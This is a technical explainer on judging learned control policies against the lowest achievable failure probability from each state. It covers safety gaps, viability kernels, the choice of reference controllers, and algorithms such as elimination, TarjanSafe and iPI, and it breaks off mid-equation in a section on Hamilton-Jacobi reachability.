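# Judging a Learned Policy Against the Best Achievable Safety From Each State

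## Background: failures that a policy could and could not have avoided

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state a system can be in. Engineers increasingly let a computer learn such rules, for driving cars or steering robots, instead of writing them by hand. The simplest measure of a policy's safety is its failure rate, the share of runs in which it reaches a failure state. A failure state is one in which the harm itself has occurred, such as a collision. The failure rate is an absolute criterion because it doesn't compare the policy with any other. A relative criterion measures how much worse the policy does than the safest possible policy could have done from the same state.

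Two crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars show where these criteria differ. On 21 May 2024, one car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. No one was injured. Waymo then filed a recall of 672 vehicles with the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and updated the software and the map. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a collision could occur when the perception system gave a pole a low damage score, the map showed no hard road edge in front of the pole, and the pole was in the car's intended path with nothing else nearby for the car to avoid.

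In January 2025 an empty Waymo was stopped in a queue of traffic in San Francisco, with another car stopped behind it. An SUV travelling at "an extreme rate of speed", according to Waymo's filing (reproduced as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*), hit the car behind and pushed it into the Waymo. The crash killed a dog and one person in another vehicle. Bigad Shaban, who covered the crash for NBC Bay Area, reported that nobody was blaming the Waymo. Any driver stopped in that queue would have had nowhere to go.

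NHTSA requires companies to report every crash regardless of fault, and, as Shaban noted, its data do not record who was to blame, so the pole crash and the SUV crash count equally in a simple total. That total is right for a city that wants to know how often these cars are involved in crashes. An engineer who wants to know whether the policy chose badly should count only the pole crash, because a different choice would have helped only in the alley. To make that judgment precisely, the engineer needs a model of what the car could have done and what would have happened as a result.

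### States, actions and the lowest achievable risk

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of the possible next states for each state and action. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything that matters for the future. For a car approaching a crossing, the state must include at least the car's speed and its distance from any pedestrian.

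Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define the minimum failure probability V_min(s) as the lowest probability of ever reaching a failure state that any policy can achieve from state s. The best achievable safety from s is 1 − V_min(s). A companion quantity, Q_min(s,a), scores a single action: it is the lowest achievable probability of failure if the system takes action a in s and makes the safest choice at every later step. Written out, with s′ for the next state,

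Q_min(s,a) = Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V_min(s′),

and outside the failure states V_min(s) is simply the smallest Q_min(s,a) among the available actions.

In a small example from Heck and colleagues, a robot has to get past three patches of ice, one after the other. It can walk round each of the first two at no risk, or cross it with a 0.1 chance of falling. It has to cross the third, with the same chance of falling. Because the robot can avoid the first two patches safely, V_min is 0.1 at all three. Crossing the first patch has a Q_min of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. A policy that crosses every patch falls with probability 0.271.

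The safety gap is the policy's own failure probability from a state minus V_min of that state, here 0.271 − 0.1 = 0.171. Incurred risk is the same excess added up over the decisions taken. Each decision contributes Q_min(s,a) − V_min(s), weighted by the probability of reaching it. The careless robot incurs 0.09 at the first patch. It reaches the second with probability 0.9 and incurs 0.09 again, which adds 0.081 and brings the total to 0.171, equal to the safety gap.

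In 1,000 runs, one would expect about 190 falls on the first two patches and 81 on the third. Comparing the policy with the safest one gives 171 needless falls. Counting every fall on the first two patches as needless would give 190, which is too many because about 19 of the robots that fell there would otherwise have reached the last patch and fallen on it.

V_min is the strictest possible basis for comparison. An evaluator may instead compare the policy's safety with that of a weaker reference controller, such as an attentive human driver, which can change the verdict.

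### Worst cases and probabilities

Worst-case models of safety ignore probabilities and count every possible outcome, however unlikely. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats safety this way, as a game between the system and its environment. The environment makes a move, the system responds, and the system wins if play never reaches a failure state. The winning region is the set of states from which the system can win against every possible sequence of environment moves. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a safe state in the same way, as one from which some strategy keeps the run safe whatever the environment does.

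This approach is attractive because the analyst needs only a list of what can happen, with no estimate of how often. On a public road, though, it has a severe drawback. If the list includes an SUV arriving from behind at extreme speed, no driver can guarantee safety in any queue, and the Waymo in San Francisco was outside the winning region well before the SUV appeared, as were most other cars in the city. The analyst must either exclude such drivers by assumption or attach a probability to them. Heck and colleagues similarly object that worst-case methods that block every action with any chance of leading to failure, however tiny, may end up blocking most actions.

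### The viability kernel and the dead end

The viability kernel is the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure with certainty. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) considers a deterministic system, in which each action has exactly one outcome. Such a system can stay inside the kernel indefinitely, but once it leaves, it fails within finite time. Every state outside the kernel is therefore a dead end, a state from which failure is certain under every policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) gives the standard example of a car that has not yet hit the pedestrian in front of it but is too close and moving too fast to avoid doing so, even if it brakes at once.

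When outcomes are random, this division no longer covers every state. The viability kernel contains the states with V_min = 0, and the dead ends are the states with V_min = 1. For example, a car nearing a crossing at a sensible speed on a road that may have black ice might be in a state with V_min = 0.01. No policy can guarantee that the car avoids a collision, so the state is outside the kernel. It isn't a dead end either, because the safest policy avoids a collision 99 times in 100. Nearly every state a real car is ever in probably has a V_min between 0 and 1, and so belongs to neither group.

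A failure is avoidable if another policy would have been safe, or safer, from the same state. For such in-between states, a single crash is little evidence of whether this was the case. If a policy crashes once from the state with V_min = 0.01, the crash may belong to the 1% that no policy could have prevented. If it crashes in 3% of a very large number of runs from there, its safety gap is 0.02, and about two thirds of those crashes are excess, though it may be impossible to tell which ones.

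The difference also matters for tracing blame to decisions. A fault is a single decision that can take the system from inside the viability kernel to outside it. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same way. The robot on the ice commits no faults, because it cannot avoid the third patch and so starts outside the kernel. Yet it falls needlessly 171 times in 1,000 runs, and incurred risk accounts for all of these falls.

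Limits on risk, like measures of it, can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is the same in every state, while a relative threshold depends on the risk of the safest available action. Where V_min is 0.01, an absolute threshold of 0.005 forbids every action, while a relative threshold of twice the minimum permits any action with a Q_min of up to 0.02. A component called a shield can enforce either kind of threshold by checking each proposed action against a safety model and replacing those that are not allowed.

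### Two meanings of "unsafe state"

Papers differ in what they mean by an unsafe state. *SafeAdapt* (2026) defines it as a state in which the agent is experiencing a safety violation. Schmalz and Jain call a state safe if a safe policy exists from it, so a state is unsafe when no policy can still rule out harm. If only contact counts as a violation, the car that is about to hit the pedestrian is in a safe state by the *SafeAdapt* definition and an unsafe one by Schmalz and Jain's.

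Both senses can appear in the same paper. Thomas and colleagues use "unsafe" for the set of violations that the engineer specifies, but a few lines later they call a state unsafe if it is either a violation or "irrecoverable", meaning that it leads to a violation whatever the agent does. In *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), by contrast, a state can be safe according to the user's specification and already be irrecoverable. A figure for how much time a policy spends in unsafe states is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. The term "failure state" avoids this problem because it covers only the harm.

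### Where the idea comes from

Researchers in several fields arrived at the same distinction, mostly under different names. Its mathematical root is viability theory, which Jean-Pierre Aubin set out in his 1991 book *Viability Theory*. The theory concerns systems that must stay within given limits for all time, and it is the source of the viability kernel. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) takes its definition of the kernel from Aubin's theory and applies it to learned policies.

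Roboticists instead described the states to avoid. An inevitable collision state is one from which every path the vehicle could physically follow ends in a collision. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the concept to aircraft. A plane that cannot hover may fly into a valley too narrow to turn around in and too steep to climb out of, making a collision inevitable some time before it happens.

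In safe reinforcement learning, where agents must learn by trial and error without causing harm, the corresponding idea is recoverability. Thomas and colleagues trace definitions like theirs to work by Hans and colleagues in 2008. Alshiekh and colleagues brought shielding into the field in 2017 from formal methods, the study of how to prove systems correct. Their example is a car heading for a cliff. The car must slow down long before the edge, before any sensor could detect a problem, and the controller must avoid every state from which the car can no longer avoid going over.

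All of this work was about building safer controllers. Later work used the distinction to judge existing ones. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) sorted crashes in simulated traffic by whether a modified planner could have avoided them. With varied simulated traffic, 80 of the 235 failures in a crossing scene were unavoidable, as were 15 of the 153 in a right-turn scene. With less varied traffic, the counts were 11 of 23 in the crossing scene and 28 of 100 in the right-turn scene. The unavoidable share ranged from about a tenth to nearly a half, depending on the scene and on how the other road users behaved. A failure counted as unavoidable if none of the modifications tried had prevented it, so a more thorough search might have lowered these numbers. Even so, they suggest that a raw failure count can depend heavily on the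 test as well as on the planner.

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues gave the argument its general form in 2022. In *Debugging a Policy*, they wrote that if a failure is unavoidable, the policy is "not actually to blame". They argued that a situation counts as a bug in the policy only if an alternative policy does better from the same state. A failure is therefore avoidable if some other policy would not have failed from that state. Earlier testing had checked only that the policy failed, which in their view makes sense only where failures are avoidable by design. Deciding whether a better policy exists can be as hard as finding the best one, and people tend to use learned policies where finding the best one is infeasible. Steinmetz and colleagues therefore settled for tests that confirm some bugs and miss others.

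## Choosing the failure, the time horizon and the controller to compare with

Whether another policy would have done better depends on what counts as a failure, how long a run lasts and which other policies are included in the comparison. An evaluator has to make these choices before computing anything, because each can change V_min substantially even if the policy under test stays the same.

### Whether stopping counts as safe

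A controller that never moves seldom causes a collision. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, had to account for this when they tested shields for systems with unreliable perception. Such a shield can classify no action as safe and block them all. They therefore sorted runs into three groups: "fail", "stuck" (the shield blocked every action) and "safe" (neither happened within the time limit). In their Refuel test, a vehicle on a grid must avoid obstacles and must not run out of fuel away from a station. One shield had no failures but got stuck in every run. At its looser settings, another never got stuck, failed in 3 to 4.5% of runs and completed the rest. Counting stuck runs as safe would rank the first shield above the second.

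This mistake is easy to spot because V_min comes out at or near 0 almost everywhere, so the safety gap equals the failure rate and the comparison adds nothing. Watching a few runs of the reference controller will also reveal it.

The usual remedy is to compare the policy only with others that make reasonable progress. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) does this to examine whether a simulated car hit a pedestrian on purpose. It compares the car's collision probability with the highest and lowest that any policy could achieve, leaving out policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. This rule still allows very slow driving. Speeds in the model are whole numbers from 0 to 5 metres per second, so a car that drives the whole street at 1 metre per second obeys the rule and may well set the minimum.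 Requiring a minimum average speed would exclude it. But a rule that is too strict removes careful policies and raises V_min, so collisions that a slightly slower car would have avoided no longer count against the policy.

The task can also require progress. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) requires a policy to avoid all bad states and also to reach a goal with probability one, because shields that only avoid harm may block every action. This guarantee doesn't limit the time taken, so a car that waits an hour for an empty road can still satisfy it. An evaluator who considers that too long has to add a deadline.

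Sometimes refusing to act hands control to someone or something else. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a stuck system might halt, take another reading or alert a human operator. The evaluator can then count failures that happen after the handover. In Scarbro and Mangal's TaxiNet test, an aircraft follows a runway centreline by camera. Their strictest shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%. A simpler shield, which used only the latest camera reading, failed in 8.5% and got stuck in the rest. If the fallback fails with probability f after taking over, the total failure probabilities are 0.255 + 0.215f and 0.085 + 0.915f. The simpler shield is safer only if f is below about 0.24, so ranking the two requires some knowledge of the fallback.

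### How long a run lasts

Suppose every step carries an unavoidable 0.1% chance of failure, such as from black ice, and a policy's poor choices double it to 0.2%. The safety gap then depends heavily on the number of steps.

| Steps | Failure probability, safest policy | Failure probability, tested policy | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.181 | 0.086 |
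| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.865 | 0.233 |
| 10,000 | 0.99995 | nearly 1 | 0.00005 |

The tested policy is twice as dangerous at every step, yet over 10,000 steps the gap nearly disappears. With an unlimited horizon it would be exactly zero. This is common. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) observe in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* that the long-run probability of a safety violation is often one, and Scarbro and colleagues observe the same of their taxiing aircraft. Jansen and colleagues add that errors in a learned model accumulate as the horizon grows, so a long-horizon V_min is also less trustworthy.

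*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) considers systems in which random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, so no controller can guarantee safety forever. It therefore uses a looser version of the viability kernel, the set of states from which some policy keeps the system safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − δ.

A short horizon misses traps that close later. In the earlier example of a plane trapped in a narrow valley, suppose the far wall is a minute away and the horizon is ten seconds. V_min at the entrance and Q_min for flying in are then both 0. About fifty seconds later V_min jumps to 1, and we can't trace the jump to any recorded decision. Jansen and colleagues' ten-step horizon had the same weakness in PAC-MAN, where ghosts could surround the player.

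If the horizon reaches the end of the run, V_min by definition stays the same on average as long as the policy takes the safest action. So if V_min tends to climb in runs where every action was the safest available, the horizon is too short or the model is wrong.

The horizon should also end at a fixed time, with the time remaining included in the state. Otherwise each decision is scored against a later deadline than the one before, and incurred risk no longer adds up to the safety gap.

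Scarbro and colleagues keep a shield's look-ahead separate from the length of the run. They prove that if a shield allows only actions with a Q_min of at most λ over its look-ahead, the probability of failure over a run of n′ steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n′. The proof assumes that the system observes its true state, starts safe and never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is 0.96, which is almost no guarantee. The look-ahead does not appear in the formula, so checking further ahead does not improve the guarantee, although it may help in a particular system.

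Some evaluators will adopt a horizon without noticing, because many learning methods use a discount factor γ, which gives later events less weight. Eisele and colleagues explain that this amounts to ending the run at a random time, after 1/(1 − γ) steps on average. A γ of 0.99 means about 100 steps, or ten seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. That is long enough for emergency braking but far too short for the valley. The length of the actual task, such as one trip or one shift, is usually a better starting point.

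### What the rest of the world may do

Carr and colleagues' shield takes the worst-case approach. It ignores probabilities, tracks every state the system might currently be in, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. This makes the guarantee robust, but when Scarbro and Mangal applied the method to TaxiNet, the winning region was empty. The method treats a state with probability 0.49 exactly like one with probability 0.0001, and with a noisy camera there is nearly always some unlikely state in which the proposed action would be wrong.

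Worst-case assumptions are cautious when used to build a controller, but they can be lenient when used to judge one. If the winning region is empty, no policy could have guaranteed safety from any state, so by this standard the tested policy never lost a guarantee, even if it drove badly.

Scarbro and Mangal's own method lies in between. They measured how often the perception network mislabels each state, put a confidence interval around each rate and assumed the worst only within those intervals. In one set of tests, they searched for the most harmful rates the intervals allowed and held them fixed for the whole run. The strictest shield's failure rate on TaxiNet rose only from 25.5% to 27%, but the share of stuck runs rose from 21.5% to 34.5%, so an evaluator who counted only failures would have missed most of the effect.

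Other agents raise a similar question. Jansen and colleagues estimated how likely the player's opponents in small arenas were to take each turning by counting how often they took it, given roughly where the player was. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend treating other people as random events in this way. They argue that it makes no difference to the agent whether others follow a sophisticated policy or chance, as long as the probabilities are accurate. That condition is hard to meet here, because the reference controller behaves differently from the tested policy and people may respond to it differently. For example, pedestrians who hang back from an aggressive car might step out in front of a gentle one.

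Cano Córdoba and colleagues' model has a setting for how much the pedestrian ignores the car. At 0 the pedestrian never steps where the car could hit them, and at 1 they ignore it completely. The researchers varied the setting from 0.1 to 0.9, and an evaluator can likewise compute V_min across a range of settings. If a collision looks avoidable at one end of the range and unavoidable at the other, the verdict depends mostly on the assumption about pedestrians.

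### What the reference controller may know

A robot must go through one of two doors. A hazard is behind the left or the right door with equal probability, and the robot cannot see which. The model has two states, "hazard left" and "hazard right". In each state, the door with the hazard has a Q_min of 1 and the other door has a Q_min of 0. V_min is 0 in both states because a controller that knows the state always picks the safe door.

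A controller that cannot tell the two states apart has to choose in the same way in both. If it goes left with probability q, its probability of failure is

0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5,

whatever q is. Without the information, then, the minimum failure probability is 0.5. A policy that always goes left fails half the time. It has a safety gap of 0.5 by the full-information standard and of 0 by the standard that gives the reference controller the same information as the policy.

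*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives a general definition of the second kind of comparison. A function f maps each full state to what the agent observes, and the comparison includes only policies that act the same way in states with the same observation. The lowest failure probability among those policies is the same-information minimum.

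The same-information standard is the right one for judging the policy, because no change to the robot's decision rule could have helped it at the doors. The full-information standard is more suitable for judging the whole system, including its sensors, because a better sensor might have prevented the failures. Comparing the two standards shows how much of the gap comes from the policy and how much from the sensors. Suppose the robot has a camera that identifies the safe door nine times in ten, but its policy ignores the camera and still fails half the time. The same-information minimum is now 0.1. Of the total gap of 0.5, the policy accounts for 0.4 and the camera for 0.1.

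Full information can be an unreasonable standard even for a whole system, because it penalizes the system for lacking information that no sensor could detect. The full-information minimum also depends on how the analyst writes the model. If the model places the hazard only after the robot has chosen, the state at the time of the choice doesn't include the hazard's location, and the full-information minimum is also 0.5. For a whole system, a sensible reference controller probably has the information that a practical sensor would provide.

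The boundary between the sensors and the policy isn't always clear. In TaxiNet, a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from each camera image, and the controller acts on the estimate. A controller given the true position could avoid failure with certainty from a suitable start. With the network's estimates, even the strictest shield failed in about a quarter of runs, though a better controller might fail less often. The network's mistakes count as sensor error if the reference controller gets the same estimates, but as errors of the learned system if it gets the camera images. A company that trained the network itself would have a weak case for giving the reference controller only the estimates. Past observations are information too, so the reference controller should be able to use them even if the learned policy doesn't store them.

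#### Luck, looking and turning back

The two standards can disagree about single runs even when they agree on the average. Weihs and colleagues give an example called Poisoned Doors, which has four doors. One door opens with a fixed code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes at random. An expert who knows the order always opens the best door. An agent that learns by copying the expert picks among the three at random and averages −2/3, when it could have learned the code and received 1 every time.

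If the loss counts as a failure, both minimums are 0, because the coded door is safe for everyone, and the guesser has a safety gap of 2/3 by either standard. Under the same-information standard, however, the incurred risk is 2/3 for every guess, so it depends only on the decision to guess. Under the full-information standard, it also depends on luck, and is 0 for a lucky guess and 1 for an unlucky one.

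A fully informed controller is also a poor standard for judging individual actions. The teacher in *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) may know the distances to nearby obstacles while its student sees only images, and *RAIL* (2026) notes that identical student observations can then correspond to contradictory teacher actions. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an informed expert never demonstrates the exploration an uninformed agent needs, because the expert has no need to look around. An evaluator who counts every departure from the expert as an error will therefore penalise a policy for looking around.

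Checking takes time, so the choice of information and the choice of horizon are linked. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to find a goal at one end. If each end is 10 steps away and the agent sees one step ahead, it needs 10 steps when it knows where the goal is. When it doesn't know, it may walk 9 steps one way, see that the goal isn't there and walk 19 steps to the other end, for a total of 28. With a battery that lasts 20 steps, the minimum probability of running out before reaching the goal is 0 if the agent knows where the goal is and 0.5 if it doesn't. With a battery that lasts 28 steps, it is 0 in both cases.

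A shortcut that allows for uncertainty now but assumes perfect observation later can miss a policy's errors. The local guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aim for has this form, and they acknowledge that it assumes a best case. If the robot in the corridor leading to the two doors can also turn back safely, the shortcut scores walking on as free of risk, because it assumes that the robot will know the safe door on arrival. Under the same-information standard, walking on has a minimum failure probability of 0.5, compared with 0 for turning back, so walking on is the error.

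Another way to test whether limited information excuses a policy's failure is to change what the policy can see. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) asks what the car that hit a pedestrian hidden by a parked truck would have done with a clear view. Along the actual run, the highest and lowest achievable collision probabilities differed by only 0.18 on average, too little to support a conclusion. The earlier study by Cano Córdoba and colleagues then varied the view, the slippery stretch of road and the pedestrian's caution. Adding 20 such variations raised the average difference to 0.5, and the car's own collision probability was close to the highest achievable. This result was correct, because the researchers had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it could.

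### Which controller sets the standard

An evaluator often wants to compare a learned policy with the best policy that has the same information, but cannot find that best policy. Carr and colleagues note that finding the policy with the highest expected reward under partial observability is undecidable in general, even with a complete model. It is possible to decide whether some policy can avoid harm and reach the goal with certainty, but this can take exponential time.

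Bounding the true safety gap is usually easier than computing it exactly. If another controller obeys the same rules and has the same information as the tested policy, its failure probability is achievable, so the gap is at least the tested policy's failure probability minus that controller's. Extra information can't raise the minimum failure probability, so the gap to the fully informed optimum is an upper bound.

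TaxiNet shows how wide the bracket can be. One of Scarbro and Mangal's shields, which relied on a single best estimate of the camera's error rates, failed in 35.5% of runs. The strictest shield failed in 25.5%, and a controller with perfect sight failed in none. The best controller with the same information as the shields would therefore have failed less often than the single-estimate shield, by between 10 and 35.5 percentage points. But the single-estimate shield got stuck less often than the strictest one. If stuck runs count as failures, the two shields' failure rates are 51% and 47%, and with 200 runs each, a 4-point difference could easily be chance.

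The meaning of the gap depends on the reference controller. A zero gap to the full-information optimum is the strongest possible result, because it means no policy could have done better under the model. A large gap to that optimum may be due to the sensors.

Comparing a policy with the best member of a restricted class shows whether a policy of that kind could do better. The class might contain all networks of a given size, or only policies that differ from the tested one in a few decisions. A zero gap proves less when the class is narrower. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) measures how far the best policy in the learner's class is from an expert with extra information. It finds that more information makes the expert better but can make it harder for the learner to match. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* addresses this by penalising the teacher for behaviour that the student cannot copy.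 *RAIL* found that this method narrowed the gap but made the teacher worse. Because a gap can shrink when the reference controller gets worse, an evaluator should always report that controller's own failure rate.

An existing baseline, such as the current software or an attentive human driver, is the natural choice when the question is whether to replace it. If a policy does worse than the baseline, some of its failures were avoidable, but beating the baseline doesn't show how many avoidable failures remain. An easy test can also hide real differences. A trained controller solved the original version of Refuel almost perfectly, which left shields little to improve, so Scarbro and Mangal made it harder by hiding the signals for a crash and an empty tank.

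Comparing the policy with a fallback controller, such as an emergency stop or a human operator, shows whether handing over in a given state would have been safer than carrying on. A system needs this comparison while it is running, but it is a poor basis for judging a whole run, because the decision that caused the danger may have come long before the fallback looks safer.

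## Computing the best achievable safety from a model

The viability kernel, as Massiani and colleagues define it, depends on endless futures, which no program can check one by one. If the model is complete and has finitely many states, though, a program can find the kernel by elimination, looking only one step ahead at a time:

1. Start with every state that is not a failure state.
2. Remove each state that has no action keeping every possible outcome inside the set.
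3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

Every state left at the end has an action that keeps all its outcomes inside the set, so a controller can stay in the set forever by choosing such actions. From a state removed in round k, the worst outcomes lead to failure within k steps whatever the controller does. Stopping after k rounds therefore leaves the states from which a controller can guarantee avoiding failure for k steps.

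### A car and a wall

A car is d cells from a wall and moving at speed v. At each step it changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1, never going below 0, and then moves a number of cells equal to its new speed. It crashes if that move is more than d cells. A car that brakes fully travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 cells before stopping, so the kernel should contain exactly the states with d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

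Elimination gives the same answer. For a car with a top speed of 5, the table shows the smallest distance still in the set after each round.

| Speed | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

A fifth round removes nothing. The last column is v(v − 1)/2.

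Suppose the policy accelerates at d = 8 and v = 3, written (8, 3). The car moves 4 cells to (4, 4), where it needs 6 cells to stop but has only 4. The policy then brakes as hard as it can, and the car slows to speed 3 and reaches (1, 3). The policy brakes fully again, but the car still has to move 2 cells and only one is left, so it crashes. The crash comes two moves after the car left the kernel. Full braking was the best available action on both moves, so the fault lies in the earlier choice to accelerate at (8, 3), where holding speed or braking would have kept the car inside the kernel.

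The same calculation can be written as a rule for updating numbers, usually called a backup. Give each failure state the value 1 and every other state the value 0, then apply

V(s) = min over actions a of max over outcomes s′ of V(s′)

to all the non-failure states until nothing changes. States that end with a value of 0 form the kernel. The starting values matter, as Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning*, point out, because loops can give the equation more than one solution. A parked car can stay parked, so its value only has to equal itself, and 1 satisfies the equation as well as 0 does. A program that started with 1 everywhere would report that a parked car is doomed. Starting from 0 leads to the smallest solution, which is the right one.

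When outcomes have known probabilities, an average replaces the maximum, so each update sets V_min(s) to the smallest Q_min(s,a) among the available actions.

The table gives the value of each action at (8, 3) when each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, leaving the speed unchanged.

| Action at (8, 3) | Reliable brakes | Brakes may fail, worst case | Brakes fail 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
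| Brake | 0 | 1 | 0.013 |
| Hold speed | 0 | 1 | 0.118 |
| Accelerate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the worst case the brakes fail every time, so every moving car is outside the kernel and the three actions look equally bad. They differ once we account for the probability that the brakes fail. Holding speed adds no risk when the brakes are reliable, but here it raises the lowest achievable risk from about 1.3% to 11.8%, adding about 0.105 to the incurred risk. Accelerating is still fatal, because at (4, 4) the car cannot stop in time even if the brakes always work.

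### Deciding one state at a time

Elimination has to hold every state in memory. Schmalz and Jain worked with problems of up to 80 whole-number variables, each bounded by 70, which allows roughly 10^147 combinations. When Jain and colleagues tried value iteration, which repeatedly applies the backup to all states, it almost always ran out of its 12 GB of memory while building the list of states.

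An evaluator seldom needs the whole kernel, however. To judge a failed run, it is enough to know whether each state the policy passed through was inside the kernel, and a test pipeline can run an algorithm to check this one state at a time. Schmalz and Jain compare three algorithms that perform this check in the worst-case sense.

TarjanSafe, which Jain and colleagues introduced, is a depth-first search. It picks an action and examines each possible outcome in the same way, going deeper until it reaches a failure state or returns to a state on its current path. It treats a return as safe, because a controller that can go round a loop forever never fails. If any outcome is unsafe, the search tries the next action, and if every action has an unsafe outcome, it marks the state as unsafe. If the search starts from (8, 3) and tries braking first, it visits (6, 2), (5, 1) and (5, 0), finds that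 the car can stay parked, and stops after four states, even if the model has thousands more.

TarjanSafe's weakness is that it may have to examine the same state many times. While a loop is still open, whether each state in it is safe depends on states the search has not finished examining, so the search cannot yet record any state in the loop as safe. If it reaches one of these states by another route, it has to examine that state again. Schmalz and Jain built a problem to exploit this. It has d layers of two states each, an action can lead to either state in the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. TarjanSafe has to follow all 2^d routes before it can close the loop. With 30 layers, there are 62 states and more than a billion routes.

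Propagation of unsafe states works backwards from the failure states, crossing off every action that could lead to one. Once all the actions in a state are crossed off, that state is also unsafe, and the algorithm works backwards from it too. This is the elimination procedure without the wasted checks, and the work grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the model. In theory, it has the best worst case of the three algorithms. In practice, it ran out of memory while listing the failure states, before it had propagated anything, because a simple condition such as "two trucks are in the same place" can hold in an enormous number of states. Schmalz and Jain also tried storing the sets of states in compressed form as binary decision diagrams, which held the failure states but grew too large after a few steps of propagation.

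The researchers' own algorithm, iPI, is a form of policy iteration. It starts with a complete initial policy, which can be the learned policy under test, and follows all the outcomes that policy allows. When an action leads to a state already known to be unsafe, iPI switches to another action, and if none is left, it permanently marks the current state as unsafe. It examines each state at most once per pass and provisionally accepts any state it has already seen. Such a state may turn out to be unsafe later in the pass, so iPI makes further passes until one finds no new unsafe states or the starting state is itself marked unsafe. Every unsuccessful pass marks at least one new state, so the number of passes cannot exceed the number of states, which rules out the exponential blow-up.

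| Algorithm | Work in the best case, if a safe policy exists | Work in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| TarjanSafe | Size of the smallest safe policy | Exponential in the size of the model |
| Propagation of unsafe states | Number of failure states | Number of transitions |
| iPI | Size of the smallest safe policy | Number of transitions × number of states |

Schmalz and Jain ran TarjanSafe and iPI on scaled-up versions of Jain and colleagues' benchmarks, with a limit of 15 minutes per state. The benchmarks include stacking blocks, balancing a pendulum, following a car, and a problem similar to the car-and-wall problem, in which a truck must not run past the end of a line. The two algorithms performed about equally well, and iPI decided almost every state within a second. Safe states tended to have a short loop nearby, and the search rarely had to go deep for unsafe states.

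Flappy Bird, which was added to test TarjanSafe's weakness, gave a different result. A bird moves up or down between fixed obstacles, and each move may, by chance, also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it returns to the left. The only safe loops run through the whole course, and the random moves to the right create a huge number of routes along them. On safe states, iPI's advantage grew exponentially with the size of the problem. On unsafe states, the difference was not significant, because a search can prove a state unsafe without following every route.

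Using the learned policy as iPI's first guess did not help. The model's default action order worked best, mainly because reordering the actions took time. An evaluator can reasonably start with iPI, which is not much slower than the alternatives on easy problems. But all three algorithms only classify states as safe or unsafe in the worst case. For the car whose brakes sometimes fail, they would classify (8, 3) as unsafe, and their output would not show that the best controller stops in time almost 99 times in 100.

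### Continuous systems

A real car's position and speed vary continuously, so no program can list its states. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability deals with such systems by computing a safety margin for each state. The engineer chooses a function g(x) that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, define the value of a state x with time τ remaining as

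V(τ, x) = sup over controls, inf over disturbances, of the smallest g reached in the time remaining.

V is the closest the system comes to failure under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbance, which might be wind or a hostile pilot. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe. The states where V is zero or negative, from which the disturbance can force a failure, make up the backward reachable tube. For many systems, V stops changing once the horizon is long enough. *Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses only this converged value function, whose positive region corresponds to the viability kernel.

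A higher Hamilton-Jacobi value means a safer state, the reverse of V_min. The value is a distance, or whatever g measures, instead of a probability, so subtracting it from a policy's failure rate would be meaningless. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m to stop. If it is 30 m from a wall, its value is 5 m. If it is 20 m away, its value is −5 m, because distance past the wall counts as negative.

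The standard way to compute V is to lay a grid over the state space and work backwards in time. Each short step Δ applies

V(τ + Δ, x) = min{ g(x), max over controls of min over disturbances of V(τ, x′) },

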